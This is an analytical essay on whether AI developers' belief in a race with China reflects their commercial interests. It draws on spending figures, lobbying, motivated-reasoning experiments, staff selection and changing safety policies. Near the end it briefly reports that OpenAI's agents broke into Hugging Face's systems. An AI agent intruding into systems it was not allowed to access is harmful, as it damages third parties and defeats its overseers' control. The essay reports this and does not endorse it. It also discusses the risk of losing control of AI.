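Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend slightly more than $53 billion over three years. The American companies' plans average about $163 billion each for the year, roughly nine times Alibaba's $18 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the American figure includes some spending that has little to do with AI, but it still fits poorly with the suggestion that American companies are short of resources compared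 with their Chinese rivals.

Fear of China matters much less to the investors who fund AI developers than to military suppliers such as Palantir, whose customers buy to prepare for an enemy.

### Prestige and recruitment

In a country that believes it is in a race, a software company can present its work as a national service. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes the Senate's 2023 and 2024 "Oversight of AI" hearings, calls one of their themes "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. OpenAI's Sam Altman linked American values to lightly regulated AI partly by talking about small businesses. Legislators who see a company this way find it harder to treat it as an ordinary business with a product to inspect.

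Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story about AGI, in which one laboratory brings humanity into a new era. He sees little of this in China. Such a story plausibly attracts researchers who could earn a good living anywhere, but there is little evidence that the race with China in particular helps companies recruit them.

Belief in a race also gives AI companies a use for former government officials. The large developers have hired former senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations to plan public strategy and assess geopolitical risks, according to *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article by the Chinese news site 观察者网. These recruits know how US officials view China, and their new jobs give them reasons to keep that view.

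### A plan that needs more of everything

Scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, is to AI developers what timetables were to the general staffs. The best reason to scale is that it has worked extremely well. Scaling also suits large companies because it lets them turn part of an uncertain research problem into orders for chips, buildings and electricity.

Transformer describes scaling as the dominant path to AGI in Silicon Valley and Washington, while several prominent Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese laboratories have too few chips and too little capital to sensibly bet everything on scaling. Experts in each country thus tend to favor the approach that their own resources allow. This may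 only be good planning, but it means that American confidence in scaling depends partly on American companies being able to afford it.

Scaling also requires developers to commit money long before they know how much they will earn. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that developing its models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). On November 2, 2026, an amended version disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That total excluded another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

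The company raised the main figure to $900.9 billion eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) breaks it down by date:

| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 12 months from September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Up to the end of 2030, including those 12 months | $451.6 billion |
| Almost entirely from 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Its commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. Its revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover these alone. Some of the contracts may require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

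That is less alarming than it sounds for a company whose revenue grew 47 percent in a single quarter. Amodei has said that he plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what he thinks possible, so that Anthropic can still pay for its capacity if demand is lower than expected. But he has said that Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it buys too little. If his estimates are accurate, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will fall short of the plan.

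The contracts oblige Anthropic to earn more money but don't directly oblige it to build more capable models, since it could keep selling the ones it has. But Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. A developer that stopped improving its models while others continued would probably lose customers and have to cut its prices further. Each developer would face less of this risk if all of them stopped at once. The contracts therefore give Anthropic a strong reason not to slow down alone and a weaker reason to oppose a limit that binds everyone.

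Many other companies depend on this growth. According to Forlini, Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Elon Musk's SpaceX has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. If Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, its suppliers would lose expected income, and some would also lose part of the value of their investment.

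An executive who decides in 2028 that AI is advancing too fast may find the company's plans hard to change because data centers are already under construction and payments are due. The younger Moltke said in 1914 that he could not change Germany's mobilization plan. Contracts are easier to change than mobilization timetables, since the parties can renegotiate them at a price, but they still give the executive a financial reason not to conclude that the company should slow down.

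### One race, two policies on chips

Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use and would like to sell more of them to China. It has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Anthropic wants tighter controls, which could hold back the Chinese laboratories it competes with. It buys large amounts of computing power in what it calls an "intensely competitive" market, so it might also benefit if the chips stayed in the United States.

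This is a reasonable case for the second test, which asks whether organizations with the same evidence but different interests reach different conclusions. Nvidia and Anthropic do, and each favors the policy that would help its business. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger controls. Two of those companies have invested in Anthropic, so owning part of a developer hasn't been enough to make them share its view.

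Both companies could still be sincere. If AGI is close and the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage, keeping chips from China makes sense. If AGI is far off, it makes more sense to get the whole world using American technology, which is roughly David Sacks's position. The companies may have started from different forecasts and reasoned correctly from them. They also have somewhat different evidence, because Nvidia knows more about the market for chips in China and Anthropic knows more about what an additional chip contributes to training a model. But each company's forecast supports the policy that would earn it more money, which is some evidence that at least one of them is biased.

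The test is less informative about the belief in a race, because both companies talk about winning. Nvidia would arguably be better off if Americans worried less about China, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, supported the use of Chinese AI models. Yet Nvidia still talks about how America "wins", which suggests that this has become the normal way to ask Washington for something. Such language is weak evidence of what the speaker believes about Chinese intentions.

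The government has given each side part of what it wanted. In July 2025 the administration published its Action Plan under the slogan "Winning the Race," and that summer it decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. National security experts objected to the sales, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

Companies' interests don't fully explain how their leaders talk about China. According to the Guardian, Amodei is the loudest critic of China among the industry's leaders, Altman and Zuckerberg talk about the contest more in business terms, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rarely mentions China in public. All four run businesses that gain from light regulation and plentiful computing power. If those interests determined what they say, they should sound more alike.

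### Does talk of China rise when regulation is proposed?

Several examples fit the fourth test, which is whether people voice a belief more strongly when something threatens the organization's autonomy. Zuckerberg raised Chinese competition at a hearing about his company's misuse of personal data, and opponents of SB 1047 and of state AI laws raised it while those rules were under discussion.

The warnings about China also changed. Zuckerberg suggested in 2018 that the United States should not regulate too much because Chinese companies faced different rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes a speaker in the later Senate hearings who cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place." The two speakers thus used China's rules to argue against American regulation, first when the rules were loose and then when they were strict. They were different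 people discussing different technologies, so neither contradicted himself. But this is what one would expect if companies settled on their view of regulation first and then cited China to support it.

Talk of a race also appears to follow real news. Within days of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment," a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans their country was falling behind (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). A new Chinese model is a legitimate reason to talk about Chinese competition, and some of the calls for deregulation in 2025 came right after such a release.

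A proper test would also need to count statements made when no bill is being considered. Suppose a company makes 40 public statements while a legislature is considering a bill and mentions China in 12 of them. In an equally long period with no bill, it makes 10 statements and mentions China in 3. It mentions China four times as often during the debate, but the share of statements that do so is 30 percent in both periods. The company is making more statements overall, as would be expected if a committee had called it to testify. Only an unexplained rise in the share would suggest bias.

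Companies also have other arguments against regulation. Irish Legal News' *Research: Big AI poses significant threat to rule of law* describes a study of 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate influence over regulation. The most common patterns included claims that regulation stifles innovation or is needless red tape. European officials have little reason to protect an American lead, so it makes sense that companies would use other arguments with them. Companies oppose regulation with different arguments for different audiences, which suggests that fear of China is not their only reason, though innovation and national security can both be real concerns.

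On this evidence, the race belief does somewhat poorly on the fourth test. Companies clearly bring up China when regulation threatens them, but nobody has shown that they do so disproportionately.

### Believing first and lobbying afterwards

The simplest defense of the developers is that they lobby for what they already believed. Aschenbrenner published his case for racing in 2024 and then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who sincerely believed his forecast of rapid AI progress would want to make those investments, though profiting from them also gives him a reason to keep believing it.

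Some of the people who warn most about China also ask for regulation. Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for stronger rules and safety measures, which a company that used the race only to escape oversight would not do. Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk expressed agreement when Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, though it calls "pace the frontier" an "incredibly hollow" phrase.

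But Anthropic has attached a condition. 观察者网 reports that the company will strongly oppose any policy it thinks would give China a chance to catch up, and Amodei has said the United States can slow down only so far. How much this matters depends on who decides whether a policy helps China. If the companies decide, they could support regulation in general but oppose each particular bill as going too far. An independent body with access to the evidence would be harder to influence, and a developer's willingness to accept its judgment would be better evidence of sincerity than a general call for rules.

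People with nothing to gain from American deregulation can also come to believe in a race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, specializes in kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. In a September 2026 post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he wrote that AI would probably match his own work, which he loved, within six months to a year. He reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." DeepSeek might gain from his effort, but his reasoning depends only on there being competitors who won't stop.

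His case counts against the idea that developers believe in a race only because the belief helps them with governments. Competition alone can produce the belief, at least about rival companies. It is a weaker explanation for why American executives so often turn that competition into a warning about China when speaking to people who could regulate them.

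## How an organization's interest becomes its members' sincere belief

Most employees of a frontier developer never speak to a legislator, and few would say they believe in racing because it helps the company. The company's interests could still bias their beliefs in several ways. People may reason toward a conclusion that suits them. The company may hire and keep people who already accept that conclusion. Outsiders may lack the information to challenge it, and leaders may come to believe arguments they first made to persuade others. Psychologists have tested the first of these in experiments, while the evidence for the other three comes mostly from history.

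### Reasoning toward a convenient conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. The bias enters when they search their memory for supporting facts and rules. They feel objective because they have reasons, and don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

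In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. This difference appeared only when the article described the risks as serious, and it did not appear among men.

In another study, by Klein and Kunda, participants expected to play a history quiz with a man who had just answered every sample question correctly. Those who expected him to be their opponent rated him as less able than those who expected him to be their partner. The future opponents also attributed more of his score to luck and thought the average student was better at history, which made his score seem less impressive. But they still rated him above average, because they could not explain away a perfect score.

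An executive judging a Chinese competitor is in a similar position, except that the convenient answer depends on the audience. It helps to see the competitor as strong when appealing for lighter regulation and as weak when appealing to investors.

The best-known experiments on this kind of bias involve a lawsuit. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes one that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 1995. Pairs of people bargained over a case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. A judge had read the same material and set an award. Each participant guessed its size and earned a small bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and delay cost both of them legal fees. If they didn't settle, the judge's award applied.

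Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others learned only after reading it and guessing the award. Of the pairs who learned their roles afterwards, 94 percent settled, compared with 72 percent of those who knew from the start. Everyone had the same facts and the same reasons to settle, so the difference must have come from reading the testimony as a plaintiff or defendant.

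Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. They found a much smaller effect in the same direction, and one of their statistical analyses favored no effect at all.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They gave the lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students and asked the students in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. In the other 26 pairs, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than defendants did, and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. In the pairs that had listed weaknesses, the gap was about $4,700 and only one pair failed to settle. The researchers had earlier tried just telling people about the bias, which made no difference. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

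Experienced negotiators can also be biased toward their own side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which argued about pay partly by pointing to comparable districts. Each side tended to choose districts that favored its own case. People who compare American and Chinese AI can likewise choose what to compare. Anthropic cites estimates that the gap between the best models is several months, while the gap in computing power could be elevenfold. Someone who wants the race to look close can compare models instead of computing power without saying anything false.

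Law students can become biased toward a side within an hour of being assigned to it. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), Spamann analyzed a classroom exercise in which 391 students took random roles in a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. More than half of those who argued for the government then predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued against it. In most of the classes, students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Asking some students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

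Students in a classroom have little reason to get the answer right, so in *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organizers assigned each team a side at random and gave it 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters about facts related to the topic and which side would win in the other rooms, and paid them for accurate answers.

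Before learning their sides, the two groups of debaters held the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs were 7 percentage points apart, with each group more inclined to believe the facts that helped its case. They also differed by 6 points in their confidence that the supporting side would win in other debates. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not make their beliefs converge, and most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much bias in their confidence.

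Kunda had suspected that when a mistake would have serious consequences for people, they might only work harder to justify what they wanted to believe. Schwardmann and his colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros and found no clear effect either way. But 50 euros matters far less than the survival of a company or humanity, so this leaves open how people reason when the stakes are that high.

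People may come to believe what serves their organization even if they gain nothing from it. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people give up the role that gave them a motive to favor one side. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to debaters thinking up more arguments for their own side and then not correcting for that imbalance. An engineer who drafts a company's case for building AI fast might come to believe it the same way, even without owning shares.

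The effects are modest, though. In the debating competitions, they averaged about a fifth of those in earlier laboratory studies, and a shift of 7 points would rarely turn a skeptic into a believer. Employees argue for their company's strategy for years instead of minutes, which could make the effect much larger. They also see far more evidence than debaters. There is no comparable experiment on the staff of a frontier developer.

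### Who joins and who rises

Practicing lawyers also tend to overestimate the strength of their side's case. But as Spamann notes, this doesn't show that representing a side changed their minds, because lawyers have some choice about whom they work for. AI researchers have even more choice about where they work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 engineers could do a job at a frontier developer and that half of them believe AI must be built fast. If 30 percent of the believers and 10 percent of the others would take the job, the company can hire 150 believers and 50 others. Three quarters of its staff would then hold the belief, although nobody had changed their mind. For self-persuasion to have the same effect on an evenly split workforce, half of the nonbelievers would have to change their minds.

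Just before OpenAI launched in 2015, Altman wrote that Google's DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the project, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Anyone who turned down such an offer and joined the new nonprofit instead probably cared a good deal about its purpose.

Promotion can add to the effect. The debaters whose own beliefs happened to match their side got higher scores from the judges, which suggests that sincere advocates are more persuasive. A company that promotes people who can win over investors, recruits and officials will therefore tend to promote believers, even if it never asks what anyone believes. The French army selected for belief more deliberately in 1911, when General Michel lost his post to Joffre after proposing a defensive plan.

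There is little public evidence on how AI companies decide whom to promote. In the most famous leadership dispute at one of them, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted against Altman, left the company the following May. These departures made the leadership more uniform, but the board had accused Altman of a lack of candor, not of moving too fast, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI selects for people who believe AI must be built fast.

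### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people showed less bias when they knew they would have to justify their judgments to others. This worked only if they were told before they saw the evidence, because people told afterwards had already interpreted it in a biased way.

This protection is weaker when an organization's audience cannot check what it hears. The German general staff explained its plans to ministers who knew too little to dispute them. A developer's critics may know as much about machine learning as its staff, but they have not seen its unreleased models. In September 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI revealed that a model more powerful than the one it had just released had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Until then, outsiders estimating how fast AI was advancing would not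 have accounted for that model.

Secrecy also affects what the companies believe about each other. A developer whose best model is still unreleased will reasonably suspect that its competitors have something similar. The suspicion is hard to disprove, and all of the companies can be partly right, since each is hiding its own progress. They therefore come to believe they are in a close race, with very little direct evidence about their rivals.

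Companies can also limit what former employees say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and threatened in its paperwork to take away shares they had already earned. Altman apologized after journalists reported this, and the company released former employees from most of the agreements. While the agreements applied, the people best placed to contradict the company's account of itself had a strong financial reason to stay silent. Their silence could also have misled the remaining employees about how many objections their former colleagues had.

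Secrecy lets an organization's mistakes last longer because fewer people can notice them, though an organization can keep secrets and still judge its situation correctly.

### Rhetoric that captures its authors

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Snyder tries to explain why several industrial powers kept expanding after expansion had begun to harm them. He argues that groups with narrow interests traded favors. In Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry got a battle fleet, which antagonized Britain, and landowners got tariffs on grain, which antagonized Russia. Few Germans would have supported these policies for the benefit of shipbuilders and landowners, so their promoters presented them as a matter of national security. They claimed that conquest was worthwhile, that rivals would back down if Germany threatened them, and that jealous enemies were encircling the country.

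Snyder thinks some of the leaders who spread these claims came to believe them through repetition. In his account, younger officials had grown up with the claims and had no memory of why anyone first made them. Leaders who still had doubts had convinced the public too well to change course. The policies also produced evidence for the myth, since Britain and Russia became more hostile once Germany had built the fleet and raised the tariffs.

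Only some of this is a change of belief. A leader trapped by public opinion may privately think the policy is foolish, but to outsiders he looks much like someone who came to believe in it. Even private papers rarely show when a person began to believe what they had been arguing for effect.

The debating experiments make the personal part of Snyder's account more plausible, since people began to believe their assigned case after preparing it for 15 minutes. In his account, an organization can also hear its own claim repeated by outsiders. In November 2024, seven years after Altman warned intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project," a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States start its own. The commission had its own reasons, and nobody has shown that it got the idea from a developer. But a researcher who joined an AI company in 2025 would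 have heard about the race from senators and official reports as well as from executives. If some of those officials had learned about it from the companies, the researcher would be counting the companies' claim as independent evidence for itself.

In Snyder's sequence, people first say something because it is useful and later come to believe it. The private emails of OpenAI's founders suggest that in the race between AI companies, the belief came first.

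### OpenAI's reasons for speed

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." In the same message, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

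Altman's email looks sincere because the founders had no product to sell or regulator to fear, but he was writing to Musk, a possible funder who was already worried about Google. In a later email, Musk said it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy."

The founders' early plans included safeguards against becoming what they feared. *OpenAI Email Archives* records that Greg Brockman hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

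Within two years of starting OpenAI, its founders suspected each other. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2017 that the structure he wanted could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They had started the company to keep DeepMind's leaders from gaining such control, and now they feared that Musk would gain it. One would expect this from people who meant what they said about concentrated power, and it also shows how easily the same fear can shift to a new rival.

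The founders then decided they needed much more money. OpenAI (2024) explains that building AGI required far more resources than they had first imagined, and that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk thought OpenAI should become part of his car company, Tesla. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that he called this the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google," and put the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google at small but not zero. OpenAI instead set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

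In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. It promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This promise was the right one to make if OpenAI's only reason for speed was to keep AGI away from careless people.

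By early 2023, ChatGPT had put OpenAI ahead of Google in the public's eyes, and Altman gave a different reason for building soon. In his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. Part of the argument was that it would be safer to discover how to build AGI while chips were scarce, before a surplus of computing power (a "compute overhang") built up. Suppose each copy needs 1,000 chips. If the world has 10,000 suitable chips at the time of the discovery, ten copies can run at once. If the discovery comes years later, when the world has 10 million, 10,000 copies could run almost immediately, and society would have much less time to adjust.

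This argument is serious, and it has an awkward implication for a company that wants more chips. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. They justified the plan by saying it would secure American leadership in AI, create jobs and bring economic benefits.

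Putting every new chip to work as it arrives does make a surplus less dangerous, as OpenAI could argue, because capabilities then rise more steadily. But it doesn't remove the danger, because a company can switch chips from answering customers' questions to running a newly discovered system. Someone who wanted to build AI quickly mainly because chips were scarce should at least have hesitated before trying to make them plentiful.

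The third test is whether people keep a conclusion after dropping the reason they gave for it, and OpenAI does rather badly on it. Its leaders argued for speed first because of Google, then because chips were still scarce, and then because of American leadership, which the company would secure by making chips plentiful. They did keep an argument about rivals through most of the period. The argument about scarce chips is the clearest failure, because their later push to make chips plentiful undermined it and the company kept going at least as fast.

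### Anthropic's path to the frontier

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. In March 2023 the company said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that some safety research is only possible on large models, so a safety company had to have them. It also said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had used its first Claude model for research in 2022 before offering it to the public.

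By that reasoning, a company has to stay near the frontier but doesn't have to lead it. A year later, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that its largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on standard tests. By April 2026 it had Claude Mythos Preview, and its leaders had added the arguments about a "race to the top" and staying ahead of China.

The 2023 document expressed a wish about the industry's pace but did not promise that Anthropic would stay behind any other company. The older reason, that researchers need powerful models to study, also still applies, and the newer reasons add to it. So Anthropic's record on the third test is better than OpenAI's. But the wish not to speed up the industry is hard to reconcile with releasing some of the world's most capable models, and each added reason allowed the company to move closer to the front.

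Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a hostile critique of Amodei, points out that he gets richer the more people believe his company will shape the future. Yet the magazine thinks he sincerely sees the world as a struggle between democracies and autocracies, and finds that more frightening than if his warnings about China were a pretext. An essay by Amodei can't show whether profit helped produce this view or whether he would have held it as a university professor.

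### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Developers have written the belief that they are in a race into their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

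The original 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, with an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

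These clauses have a sound basis, since withholding a dangerous model prevents little harm if a similar one is already available to everyone. But they also rest on the weakest premise in the argument for racing, that one company's restraint has little effect on the total danger. And if several developers have such clauses, the least careful of them sets the standard for the rest. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and one company released a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, two others that had promised 8 could each drop to 4 and truthfully say that they were still more careful. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

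Motivated reasoning would do the most damage when staff judge a competitor's safeguards. They would have to estimate those safeguards from outside, probably just before a release the company wanted to make, and the more careless they found the competitor, the less they would have to do on safeguards of their own.

### Good reasons to change one's reasons

A developer can reply that the world changed and that its reasons for speed should have changed too. In 2015 nobody knew that scaling would work so well. By 2019 there was good evidence that AGI would be expensive, and by 2025 Chinese companies had become serious competitors. Someone who gave the same reason for speed in all three years would be more suspect than someone who responded to new evidence. Anthropic could add that in 2023 it hoped other companies and governments would adopt limits like its own, and that when they did not, it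 was reasonable to reconsider a pledge to stop even if others continued.

Much of this is persuasive for each change taken separately, but nearly all the changes favored going faster. If the changes had been independent and equally likely to favor going faster or slower, four in a row would favor speed only one time in 16. They weren't independent, so that figure exaggerates the case. Selection among companies also contributes to the pattern. A company whose leaders concluded in 2019 that they should stop would not be a frontier developer today, and nobody would be examining its reasons. The companies that remain would show a run of arguments for speed even if everyone in the industry had reasoned honestly.

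When a company changes its reasons for building AI fast, the new reason is more convincing if it could also justify slowing down, and if the company does slow down when it applies that way. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came out in favor of pacing, and OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So the conclusion that AI must be built fast is not completely fixed at either developer.

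### The departures of 2026

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and in September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He said he would not contribute to what he saw as a race between the two companies to build systems that people might be unable to control. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives." By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

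These departures are consistent with selection. Each one removes a critic, so the average belief of those who remain shifts slightly toward speed without anyone being persuaded. Two departures are far too few to measure this effect at companies that employ thousands. A fair count would also include people who left because they found their employer too cautious, and they have less reason to announce it.

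In his reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger publicly shared Coxon's alarm and said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. But he thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. He and Coxon seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about whether working at Anthropic reduces it. If that is typical, selection may leave a company full of people who fear AI but believe their own company should be the one to build it. This would help explain why people who see a risk of extinction keep building AI.

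On October 8 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He had long worried about the pressure to compete. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that this pressure makes developers less cautious, which raises the risk that humans lose control of AI.

If many people took Bengio's advice, the selection effect would grow stronger. The companies would lose the employees most likely to object to a release or report a problem, and new staff would meet fewer colleagues who doubted the strategy. But people who leave can speak more freely, and a company that keeps losing safety researchers may have to change to keep the rest. Which effect is larger depends on how much influence the critics had inside the company. If they lost most of their arguments there,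 their departure would make little difference internally, and they could tell the public what they had seen.

### Telling selection from persuasion

A single survey of a company's staff could not show whether they already believed that AI must be built fast when they joined or came to believe it at work. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, starting when the company offers them a job, and include those who decline the offer or later leave.

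Suppose a company's 100 employees think, on average, that there is a 60 percent chance that a rival will gain a grave advantage if the company slows down. Over the next year, 20 employees who averaged 40 percent leave, and 20 who average 80 percent join. The 80 who stay averaged 65 percent at the start. If none of them changes their mind, the company's average still rises to 68 percent because of who left and who joined. If the average instead rises to 72 percent, the people who stayed must have moved from 65 to 70. Selection then accounts for 8 of the 12 points and changed minds for the other 4.

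Even those 4 points might come from good evidence. To find out, the researchers could follow independent experts who see the same material under a confidentiality agreement and own no shares in any developer. If both groups moved by 5 points, the staff probably learned something true, but if only the staff moved, the cause was probably their work or their interests.

Companies could separate the two more easily by random selection. A developer that needs ten people to draft its next submission to the government could choose them at random from 40 volunteers, and ask all 40 to forecast Chinese progress before and after the drafting. Any extra shift among the ten, compared with the other 30, would show how writing the argument affects the people who write it. Because the forecasts would be dated, anyone with access could check in a year or two which group had been closer to the truth.

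## Cases in which AI developers held back or asked to slow down

AI developers have held models back several times since 2019, and on September 12, 2026, leaders at four of them publicly supported slowing down. A developer that believed in building AI fast only because it benefited from doing so would have little reason to hold back a finished model, and even less to ask for limits on its whole industry, so any explanation based on organizational interest has to account for these cases.

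### Models held back before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI then published larger and larger versions, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell, and the decision drew a lot of press coverage. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet, which allowed the company both to cut off abusers and to charge for access.

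Organizational interest explains well both why Google held back its chatbots and why it later hurried to announce one. Google had capable chatbots before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 but did not offer them to the public. Its executives told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have taken business from Google's very profitable search engine. Once ChatGPT made that threat real, Google announced its own chatbot within about ten weeks.

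Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model is harder to explain as self-interest. The company trained the model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and did not release it until March 2023. Anthropic was young and had little revenue, and waiting let OpenAI reach the public first. But it released the model within four months of ChatGPT, so its restraint did not last long once a competitor's product was out.

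### Restricted releases in 2026

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, defenders gained time to fix the software vulnerabilities that the model could find. In October, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, although the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis then ranked it above every other model. Companies also restrict access for commercial reasons, such as having too few chips to serve everyone, so a limited release by itself is weak evidence of caution. The evidence is stronger for Mythos Preview because the danger was specific and outsiders could see the repairs.

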